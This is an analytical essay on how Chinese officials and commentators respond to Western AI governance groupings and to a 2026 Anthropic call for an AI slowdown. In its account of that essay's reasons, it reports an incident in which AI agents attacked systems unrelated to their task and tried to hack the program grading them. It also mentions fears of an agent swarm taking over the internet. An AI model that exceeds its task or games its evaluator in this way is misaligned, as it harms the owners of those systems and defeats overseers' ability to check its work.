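The network's founders evidently chose partners they trusted, and China was not one of them. China had no single institute to send, which may partly explain its absence. Chinese institutions set up a joint counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, only in February 2025. But Kenya joined the network before it had an institute, so having one was not a strict condition. The network could not impose rules, but methods for deciding whether a model is dangerous tend to become standards, which gives an advantage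 to the countries that helped develop them.

The Chinese government appears to have said little in public about the network. The best-developed criticism of this kind of cooperation came from an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum organised by China's internet regulator. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the committee's November 2025 report, which is summarised in AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI. The committee observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety evaluations of frontier models. It called for a UN-centred system with shared testing tools, early warning of dangers, and emergency procedures that could suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment.

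These experts object to the small group because they want international control to cover more countries, and their proposal has a good deal in common with an IAEA-style agency. This is some evidence that the complaint about clubs need not be an excuse for avoiding oversight. But they were speaking as experts, and the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI.

### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and shipping. The founding members were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. India signed in February 2026, on the last day of the AI summit in New Delhi (Bhandari, *India Signs the Pax Silica*, 2026). The European Union joined in June. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) referred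 to better coordination "among trusted allies and partners". Membership was due to reach 24 by the end of that month.

The declaration does not name China, but Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), writing for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, think it is best understood as a response to China's growing strength, especially in rare earths. The State Department called the arrangement "positive-sum" and said it was "not about isolating others", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. But Asia Times quotes an American description of the group as a G7 for the AI age, whose members would work on "aligning our export controls" and securing choke points in supply chains. Countries that depend on China for minerals have a defensive reason to join, but aligned export controls would make it harder for China to buy chips whatever the members' motives.

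China's first official reaction was mild. When an AFP reporter asked about the pact on 12 December 2025, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said only that everyone should follow market principles and keep supply chains stable. He did not mention small circles in this answer (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on December 12, 2025*, 2025).

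Commentators were blunter. In June 2026 Zhou Chengyang, a Chinese political commentator, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026) that the initiative was meant to build an exclusive AI supply network and was aimed mainly at China. He expected shared export controls to make advanced chips harder to get and Chinese countermeasures less effective. He also saw a challenge to the Belt and Road programme, because Greece, Panama and the Philippines have important ports and shipping routes.

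Chinese officials sharpened their language over the summer as the United States put pressure on other countries. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed an American statement on AI in June, including the members of Pax Silica. The letter told them to "choose deliberately" and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Governments that joined WAICO, China's new rival framework, would probably lose their place in the American one. WAICO had 38 members by then, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

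Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China did not want to form camps and that every country could choose its partners according to its "national conditions". Three weeks later, Guo criticised exclusive groupings when asked about an American pilot project in Panama to check the origin of cargo for AI infrastructure. Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026) attributes the claim that the project served a "tech blockade" to unnamed media, so Guo did not have to make it himself.

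In November ten Pax Silica participants (the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes a wish to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. No member of the European Union signed, which leaves a large gap in this smaller group's hold on the supply chain, because the most advanced chip factories need machines from the Netherlands.

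The foreign ministry responded with its usual objection to ideological lines and exclusive blocs, according to *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) in Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry. The article added that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries", although the pact concerns supply chains and does not decide who may take part in governance. It also quoted a Spanish think tank's judgement from January that Pax Silica still had no means of implementation. The next day, the newspaper's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the new declaration a blockade of the AI supply chain. A statement of principles with no means of implementation can hardly be a blockade yet, though it could become part of one if its signatories matched their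 export controls to American ones.

Pax Silica fits the charge best of all these groups. It selects its members, it deals with things China needs, and the American letter treated membership as a reason to stay out of a Chinese organisation. It is also the group least like an IAEA-style agency. It has no inspectors and sets no limits on AI, and it most resembles the supplier groups that control nuclear exports.

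### The G7's "trusted partners"

The idea of "trusted partners" arose from an American restriction that hurt US allies. The US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds. A few days later, in June 2026, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Italy) met in Evian, France. According to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders had discussed exempting a limited number of partners from the suspension.

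The idea was tentative. Much of the discussion took place on the sidelines of a dinner, mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and one source said the partners could be countries or companies. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

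China was not at the summit and would not have been a trusted partner. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) explains that wider access would help members build cyber defences against rivals such as China. But the scheme would have taken little from China, since Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese customers. It would mainly have restored access for allies who had just lost it, so it is a poor example of a plan to hold China back.

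Another proposal at the summit more closely fits Chinese officials' complaint about rule-writing. The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set international rules for AI. Two American laboratories were asking a group without China to write rules for the world. But the proposal came from companies, and the reported joint statement did not go nearly so far.

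On the summit's last day, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited every country to join a global AI cooperation organisation that China was setting up. Zhao Haibing, a vice-chair of China's main economic planning agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development". Quartz reports that the two were presenting a Chinese white paper on global governance. The Next Web interprets the criticism as aimed at Washington, which seems likely, though Zhao's reported remark does not mention the trusted-partner idea.

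Two other Chinese remarks from that month are easy to misread as reactions to the scheme. On 5 June, before the suspension, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries" (People's Daily's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). On 18 June Lin told the G7 to stop using "small clique" rules, but he was talking about critical minerals (China Daily's *China urges G7 to abide by market economy principles* (2026)).

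### Where the phrases come from

Chinese diplomats used all these phrases about trade and alliances before they used them about AI. The table gives early or prominent examples, and older ones may exist.

| Date | Speaker or document | Phrase in English | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2020 | Xi Jinping, to Asia-Pacific business leaders | "small circle" | Trade |
| 25 January 2021 | Xi, to the World Economic Forum | "small circles" | International relations |
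| 21 September 2021 | Xi, to the UN General Assembly | "true multilateralism", "small circles" | International relations |
| 16 November 2022 | Chinese government paper on AI ethics | "exclusive groups" | AI |
| 18 July 2023 | Ambassador Zhang Jun, at the Security Council | "exclusive small clubs" | AI |
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | "exclusive groups" | AI |
| 13 April 2026 | 16 Chinese science societies | "exclusive 'small circles'" | AI research and governance |
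| 15 September 2026 | Foreign ministry spokesperson | "true multilateralism" | The calls for an AI slowdown |

The wording varies partly because of translation. "Small circles", "small clubs" and "small clique" are all natural translations of *xiao quanzi*, which in ordinary Chinese means a clique of friends. "Exclusive groups" translates the more formal *paitaxing jituan*, which could equally be translated as "exclusive blocs" and sounds more like Cold War language.

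China had praised multilateralism for decades, but the word "true" became prominent in 2021, when the Biden administration was rebuilding American alliances and calling that multilateralism too. Chinese diplomats wanted a way to say that an alliance was the wrong kind of multilateralism, and some called it "pseudo-multilateralism". Six days after Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced their AUKUS defence pact, Xi said in his speech to the General Assembly that there was only one international system, with the United Nations at its core.

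The phrases are so general that their use in a statement about AI reveals little about Chinese AI policy. In February 2026 Lin used "small circles" about an American alliance on critical minerals, according to China Daily's *'Small circles' disrupting global economic, trade order, says China* (2026). A spokesperson can use the same sentence about almost any Western group that excludes China. Its use about an AI proposal is evidence that the ministry dislikes the proposal's backers, but not that officials have studied the proposal's terms.

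The science societies' statement is more specific because it followed an actual exclusion. In late March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology and several other scientific bodies announced a boycott of a leading AI conference after its organisers, citing a US sanctions list, barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers. On 13 April, sixteen societies affiliated with the association issued an initiative on AI governance that opposed "academic barriers" and "exclusive 'small circles'", as Xinhua Silk Road's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) reports.

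The societies also wanted all countries to take part equally in AI research and governance, and called security the baseline for both. Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative* adds that they saw a role for scientific associations in setting standards. At the launch, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said governance was falling behind the technology and gaps in capability between countries were widening. The text bears the name of a "Global Science and Technology Society", though all 16 bodies that issued it are Chinese. It does not appear to address whether an international body should have inspection powers.

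### What the slogan promises and leaves open

"True multilateralism" commits China to some positions. Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice foreign minister, gave the most detailed recent statement of them at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he asked for rules and standards "based on broad consensus" and wanted the United Nations to play "a central role". He did not use the slogan, but this is what it usually means. Chinese texts add that states should take part as equals and that rules should respect each country's conditions.

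These demands are mostly about procedure, and an agency with almost any powers could meet them. A UN body in which every state had a vote could send inspectors into data centres, or it could only hold an annual conference. Ma did not say in the speech which China would prefer, whether the rules should be binding, or what should happen to a country that broke them.

Giving the United Nations a role in AI governance would not by itself guarantee equal participation, because UN bodies differ so much. The General Assembly gives every country one vote. The Security Council, which can impose penalties, has only 15 members, five of which have a veto. Ma called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable", a position that is hard to reconcile with equal participation but understandable given China's veto. The IAEA has close links to the United Nations and a governing board of 35, with a share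 of the seats reserved by statute for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. China holds one of those reserved seats, and its diplomats might accept an unequal AI agency that gave China a similar place, as they accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Respect for national conditions is the part of the slogan most likely to clash with inspection. It causes no difficulty for chatbot content, which OpenAI's founders were also willing to leave to each country. But it would make a cap on computing power unenforceable, because an inspector cannot check a limit that each government adjusts to its own circumstances. Requiring broad consensus could have much the same result if it allowed any large country to block a rule. American negotiators could find out how much of China's position is principle by offering it an equal part in designing an agency, and then asking whether it would accept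 inspectors.

Chinese practice also departs from the slogan. In June 2026 Zhao recommended AI partnerships within BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, as Quartz reported. Both choose their members, and neither includes the United States. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026) records a question from a reporter for the state broadcaster CCTV about claims that China was using its own AI conference to win support from developing countries and gain dominance. Open invitations from China can evidently make other governments suspect a bid for dominance, which is also why China suspects closed ones.

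### The American refusal of UN control

UN Secretary-General Guterres, the most prominent official to support an IAEA-style agency, was not speaking for an exclusive club of countries. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the new scientific panel and the yearly dialogue on AI would give every country "a seat at the table". Ma welcomed both the panel and the dialogue.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, spoke next and said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among "ideological fixations" that endanger progress, dismissing the main reason people give for wanting an agency. Instead, he offered packages of American technology to allies and trading partners. The Stimson Center noted that his tone differed from that of earlier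 American statements at the Council.

This was settled policy. Kratsios repeated it at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States did not see the United Nations as the place to manage AI and preferred to work with like-minded nations.

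The refusal badly weakens the idea that a global AI agency is an American plan for containing China. If it were, the US government should have wanted the agency, or at least kept the option open. In that debate, China was closer than the United States to the people who want international control. A defender of the containment reading could reply that the plan belongs to American companies, or that a later president might take it up. Both are possible, but then the charge is about what the United States might do with an agency rather than its present policy.

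Yet the same speech supports the complaint about clubs. A government that rejects UN control and then recruits selected partners for Pax Silica is doing roughly what Chinese officials accuse it of. The complaint is therefore strong against current American policy but weak against Guterres's proposal, which supporters of true multilateralism ought to like.

Developing countries have their own version of the complaint. In the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected that a few countries and companies dominate both the development and regulation of AI, and Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Neither limited the criticism to the West, and China is open to it too, as one of the few countries that build frontier models.

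### The case for small groups

Governments that prefer small groups have two serious arguments, speed and trust. AI models change within months, and negotiations among 193 states usually take years. At the Seoul meeting on military AI, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans said that "we will never have the whole world on board", DW reported. If every country had to agree before any could act, the slowest or least willing would determine when the rules took effect.

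Trust matters most in testing. To find out whether a model can help someone attack a power grid, testers work out how to get that help from it, and their notes would be useful to an attacker. Members of the safety network could reasonably hesitate to share such notes with a government they suspect of hacking them. This justifies keeping some results secret from China, but not excluding it from discussions about what to test for or how much risk is too much.

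A small group can also admit more members later. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its standards now apply almost everywhere. China joined in 2007 and has helped set them since. Defenders of small groups can cite this as a success, because the standards might not exist if the founders had waited for everyone. A Chinese official could answer that China spent 18 years outside while others wrote the rules, and that an AI regime might settle much more in that time.

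Speed is a weaker reason to leave China out of an agreement on limits for frontier AI. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of the world's computing capacity, according to a Stanford estimate that Quartz cites, so agreeing on rules faster without China would achieve little. The smallest group that could make such limits work would be the United States and China. If those two reached an agreement by themselves, Chinese diplomats would have to defend rules that most of the world had no part in writing.

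## A worked case in the Chinese response to the 2026 calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that asked the AI industry to slow down and the US government to keep advanced chips from China. Within a week, the Chinese foreign ministry had answered questions about it twice, *Global Times* had run an editorial and three long articles, and a commentator had compared the proposal to a banquet at which the host plans to kill a guest. The case is a good test of the containment reading because a single essay asked for both limits on AI and controls on chips.

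### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Both reasons concern the behaviour of American companies' systems, and neither depends on China.

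Under the essay's proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access employees have, much as bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible and verifiable.

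None of the three steps creates an international agency. The evaluators would be private organisations, the second step is an arrangement among companies with some government help, and the third is a negotiation between states. Chinese replies to the plan are therefore only indirect evidence of Chinese views on an IAEA-style agency.

For the third step, Amodei looked to the Cold War. Fox News' *Anthropic CEO likens AI fight with China to Cold War* (2026) reports that he compared the contest to nuclear tensions and called for talks like those that limited American and Soviet arms. Those talks are a different precedent from the IAEA because the agreements of the 1970s set up no inspectorate, and each side checked the other mainly with its own satellites.

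The United States also kept its COCOM embargo on the Soviet Union throughout those talks, which set a precedent for negotiating limits with a rival while denying it technology. But the Soviet Union built its own missiles, so the embargo had little effect on the number of weapons under discussion, and the 1972 agreement let the Soviets keep more launchers than the United States had. Chip controls, by contrast, directly reduce the computing power that an AI agreement would probably limit.

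In the passages on China, Amodei called for a ban on selling chips and for action against smuggling, Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China and quoted the most important one, Amodei's claim that the measures, if carried out well, would hold China back enough to "widen America's lead significantly" within three to five years. Amodei also acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

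Even the general case for pacing AI development assumes that the United States stays ahead. Amodei argued that coordination would buy time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", so a Chinese reader could see the motive of preserving that lead stated openly.

### The foreign ministry's two answers

The foreign ministry first responded on Monday 14 September. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper the governance of AI and serve no one's interest. He said everyone should promote open and inclusive development instead. In English, his statement sounds like a dismissal of fears about AI.

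Judging by the Chinese wording, however, the fear Guo had in mind was probably fear of China. Yicai, citing the state broadcaster, reported that Guo objected to people who "spread all kinds of threat narratives". The reporter had asked about American AI companies that called China's AI development a threat to the United States. On that reading, Guo gave no view on whether frontier AI should slow down.

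*Global Times* described the exchange in two ways. On 16 September, Qi (2026) wrote in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Guo was responding to the "slow down" narrative. Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) said the question was about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. The second description fits the Chinese record better, although Xinhua's English dispatch mentions both subjects.

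On 15 September a reporter asked Guo to expand on this answer and to say how China assessed the danger that AI could help someone make biological weapons. Xinhua's Chinese report of the briefing includes the second question, but the English version, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), reduces it to a general question about risk.

Guo's reply was milder than the first and much closer to Amodei's own worries. Guo said that because AI was developing so fast, governments needed to calibrate regulation and "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Guo pointed to version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before with an updated classification of risks. At the end of the reply, Guo called for true multilateralism with the United Nations as the main channel, and said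 that no country or company could find an effective solution alone.

That last remark is the closest Guo came to criticising the plan. It is a fair objection to the first two steps, which leave China out, but hardly to the third. In the two reported answers, Guo did not mention chip controls, hegemony or the Cold War, or say whether China would accept a slowdown. Diplomats had a reason to be careful, since Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September, so the mild tone does not prove that officials privately thought well of the essay.

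### A commerce ministry statement from before the essay

In one report, a second ministry seems much harsher. Stan wrote on 14 September that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan found it odd that a ministry would treat a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

The ministry was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies distil US models on an industrial scale, not to the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates the statement to Wednesday 9 September, three days before the essay appeared. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, link the words about hegemony to an advisory from several US agencies.

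The mistake is easy to explain because Amodei's essay also called for a crackdown on distillation, so *Global Times* repeated the ministry's statement towards the end of its first report on him. But the newspaper said that the statement had come "just days before". The error matters because Stan's version would be the clearest example of a Chinese ministry condemning a safety proposal as a bid for hegemony. In the real statement, the ministry defended Chinese companies in a trade dispute and threatened countermeasures, but also offered "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on AI as equals.

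### What Global Times added

The tabloid Global Times made the charge of containment openly. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes an editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was "to attempt to curb China’s AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper also alleged a plan to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of global AI governance. It argued that excluding China would be short-sighted because it would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

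Reuters' report on the editorial was online by half past twelve on Monday, about three hours before Yicai published Guo's first answer, so the editorial was not elaborating on the ministry's line. Guo spoke after the tabloid had set out the containment reading in full, and did not adopt it. Guo's words "confrontation and vicious competition" are critical, but they describe conduct that Guo wanted to stop, whereas the editorial makes a claim about Amodei's real motive.

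Westerners also drew comparisons with the Cold War. The technology site The Decoder had already likened an earlier Amodei essay, "Policy on the AI Exponential", to a Cold War playbook for the AI age, and Amodei himself had just invoked Cold War arms talks.

In the paper's news report of 14 September, three researchers explained the charge. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought it contradictory to admit that pacing AI development needs China's participation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to competition from Chinese open models, which are cheaper than Anthropic's closed ones. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more dangerous than it is. Liu argued that a company whose product seems to decide the future of civilisation becomes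 "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and keeps competitors out, but also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

Later articles broadened the accusation. In the 18 September piece, Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, described the call as an attempt by the front-runners to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University expected safety tests, outside audits and compliance rules to slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who can afford the costs. This is a common objection to regulation in any industry and would apply as much to small American companies as to Chinese ones.

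Another Fudan University analysis, of a report Anthropic published earlier in 2026, is much calmer. It describes a proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause the training of frontier models to allow time for safety work, and notes the proposal's strict conditions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's report also said that a meaningful pause would require agreement from laboratories in several countries. The September essay was more provocative partly because it combined a similar idea with an explicit plan to slow China.

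### Li Yuhua's banquet

The commentator Li Yuhua made the most developed Chinese argument in an article that first appeared on a WeChat account. The business site Huxiu republished it on 17 September as *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), which means roughly "Behind the hidden battle over America's AI slowdown, another Hongmen banquet for China". In 206 BC the warlord Xiang Yu hosted his rival Liu Bang at a feast at Hongmen, where one of Xiang's advisers had arranged for a sword dancer to kill Liu. Chinese speakers use the name for any invitation that conceals a trap.

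Li sees the call for a common slowdown as a trap because either answer would hurt China. If China joined, it would accept rules that kept it behind, and if it refused, other countries would accuse it of rejecting responsibility for AI safety.

According to the site's summary of the article, enforcing a common slowdown would require model tests, monitoring of computing power and third-party checks. The summary adds that American companies and research groups already have methods for much of this, so their industry standards could become the template for international rules and directly limit China's room to catch up. This could happen without a rule written against China, because a test built around the way American laboratories train and document their models would be harder for everyone else to pass.

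Anthropic's own publications give good support for this worry. In the second step of Amodei's plan, companies in democracies agree on standards before or without China. In a post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic described a favourable future in which the United States has kept its advantage in computing power and "democracies set the rules and norms around AI". The company thought safety talks with China were also most likely to succeed in that future. A Chinese negotiator would almost certainly see the implication that the talks would go best once China was too far behind to shape the rules.

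Still, Chinese testers could help revise standards that began in another country, and an agreement could let each side use its own tests as long as both covered the same dangers. Li's argument is a strong reason to insist on such terms and less of a reason to refuse to negotiate.

One of the article's arguments also weakens its conclusion. Li thinks Elon Musk backed the slowdown partly because his company xAI is behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If all the leading laboratories take longer to test and release models, xAI gets time to catch up. By the same logic, a common slowdown should help Chinese laboratories, which are also behind. But xAI, unlike Chinese laboratories, can buy as many American chips as it can afford. Li's case therefore depends more on the chip controls staying in place, as Amodei wants, than on the slowdown, unless the slowdown held everyone to the same rate of growth.

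No one with the power to invite China to join a slowdown had done so either. The day after the essay appeared, Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. That worry about a Chinese refusal could turn into the accusation Li expects. But in September 2026 the US government rejected a slowdown for itself and was not asking China to join one.

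### The charges against the text

The table sets the main Chinese charges beside what Amodei wrote.

| Charge | What Amodei wrote | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei wants to slow China's AI (Xiang, the editorial) | The controls should slow China and widen the American lead. | True, by Amodei's own account |
| Amodei asks for cooperation and containment together (Xiang) | China must take part in global pacing, and the chip controls should tighten. | True, though states have combined the two before |
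| The plan would exclude China from AI governance (the editorial) | Democracies coordinate in one step, and talks with authoritarian governments are another. | True of the second step, false of the third |
| American standards would become world rules (Li) | Companies in democracies would write common standards. | Plausible, but a later negotiation could change them |
| The concern for safety is a cover (the editorial, several analysts) | The dangers Amodei describes come from American systems. | The text alone cannot settle it |

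Amodei openly stated his aim regarding China's relative position, so the containment reading does not depend on inferring hidden motives from chip controls. The American critic Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes him telling CBS that he has "a hawkish position on China".

Amodei wants an American lead because he believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks this belief is "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. Chinese analysts could consider these questions valid without thinking that Amodei is lying.

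### Whether the safety worry is a pretext

Showing that Amodei's concern for safety is a pretext requires evidence that he does not hold it, or would not act on it if doing so were unprofitable. Chinese writers instead mostly offer evidence that Anthropic stands to gain.

The *Global Times* investigation cites a Reuters report that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion in a stock market listing at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and notes that the essay appeared one day after those plans became public. It also lists deals for computing power that would be odd for a company expecting to need less of it: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon, and about $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX.

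Li offers a more careful explanation of how Anthropic could profit from a slowdown. The company's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May, and investors expected $190–200 billion in 2028. It could not afford a fall in demand for AI. But if every laboratory released new models less often, Anthropic's existing models would earn money for longer, and it could use more of its chips to serve customers and fewer to train the next model. Common safety standards would also reward the company that had already spent most on safety. On this account, Anthropic could consistently buy chips while calling for slower frontier development.

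The weakness in Li's argument is that it relies on a different commercial motive for each supporter. In Li's account, Anthropic wants to be the referee, OpenAI wants relief from the cost of the race, and Musk wants time to catch up while selling computing power to Anthropic. Each motive is believable, but together they do not amount to a plan to freeze the companies' ranking, because Musk's company would gain by changing it. If a leader, a follower and a supplier all have selfish reasons to back a proposal, a company's support is little evidence of whether it is sincere.

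The timing is also ambiguous. Zhang Xiaorong suggests that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. But such talk could also frighten investors, and companies preparing for a listing rarely warn that products like theirs might escape control. Another likely prompt that week was the public resignation on 8 September of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". One of Coxon's posts had 172 million views within about a week.

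Coxon is also one of the better sources on whether AI developers believe their own warnings. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes Coxon as insisting that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt". Coxon had just left the company in protest and so had much less reason to advertise for it. However, Coxon's complaint that the companies were not acting responsibly supports the Chinese observation that their conduct did not match their warnings.

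The worry also predates the listing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up published in November, Amodei (2026) recalls work on AI risks in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Many of those employees presumably hold shares, so their signatures are weaker evidence than a resignation, but it is hard to believe that so many people coordinated a pretext.

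Critics focus mostly on the companies' conduct. *Global Times*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, asked why companies that thought their models dangerous did not simply slow down on their own, and accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so they could form a cartel. One answer is Li's description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like to slow down but none dares to go first. In that position, a company might keep going whether it was frightened or cynical, so its failure to slow down is poor evidence of bad faith, though also a good reason not to take its word for anything.

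Sacrifices that Anthropic made alone would be stronger evidence about the pretext claim. By November it had begun to work with embedded evaluators, as the first step required. This reduces the company's secrecy and exposes it to embarrassing reports, but does not in itself slow it down. Amodei also proposed legislation that would put speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and said that Anthropic was taking first steps towards following the proposed principles voluntarily. If the company delayed a profitable model under those rules while a competitor went ahead, the pretext claim would be very hard to defend.

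On the evidence so far, the strong version of the claim is probably wrong. Amodei seems to fear what AI might do, and also to want Anthropic to prosper and the United States to stay ahead of China. The plan addresses all three concerns. Karpf (2026) makes a more useful criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* by granting that the fear of AI may be genuine. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to regulate, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Chinese officials could ask the same question about the rules for a slowdown without having to prove anything about Amodei's motives.

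### The White House and the slowdown

President Trump rejected the idea within two days, saying on 14 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers, that the United States was ahead of China, and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. So the people who controlled American policy opposed this supposed means of containing China because they expected it to help China.

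In *Global Times*, Qi tries to fit this into the containment reading. The experts Qi quotes say the call to slow down and the refusal to do so share the same logic. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought officials wanted to keep American hegemony and companies wanted to stop others from closing the gap. Ma predicted that "no company will actually slow down."

This is partly right as a description of American politics, since both camps put the lead over China near the centre of their argument. But it makes the containment reading almost impossible to test, because proposing a slowdown and refusing one would both count as containment. It also omits the practical difference that American laboratories would accept limits and outside evaluators under Amodei's plan, but not under Trump's approach that September.

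Western critics usually made the opposite objection, that a slowdown would help China, as in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That may be true, and it helps explain Amodei's demand for a crackdown on distillation. The reply also gives Chinese readers another example of safety advocates counting a slower China among the benefits of their plan.

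American policy had moved a little by November. The follow-up essay reports that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. Amodei's position on China was unchanged. In the new summary of the third step, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

This is the part of the plan that China is least likely to accept, and some American supporters of pacing say so. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and proposes threatening to restrict trade until China accepts mutual limits. This proposal takes the lock-in charge seriously as a bargaining problem, but Chinese negotiators would have to accept limits on AI under an explicit threat to their supply of technology,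 which is very nearly what Li means by a banquet at Hongmen.

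## What China offers instead, and its own export controls

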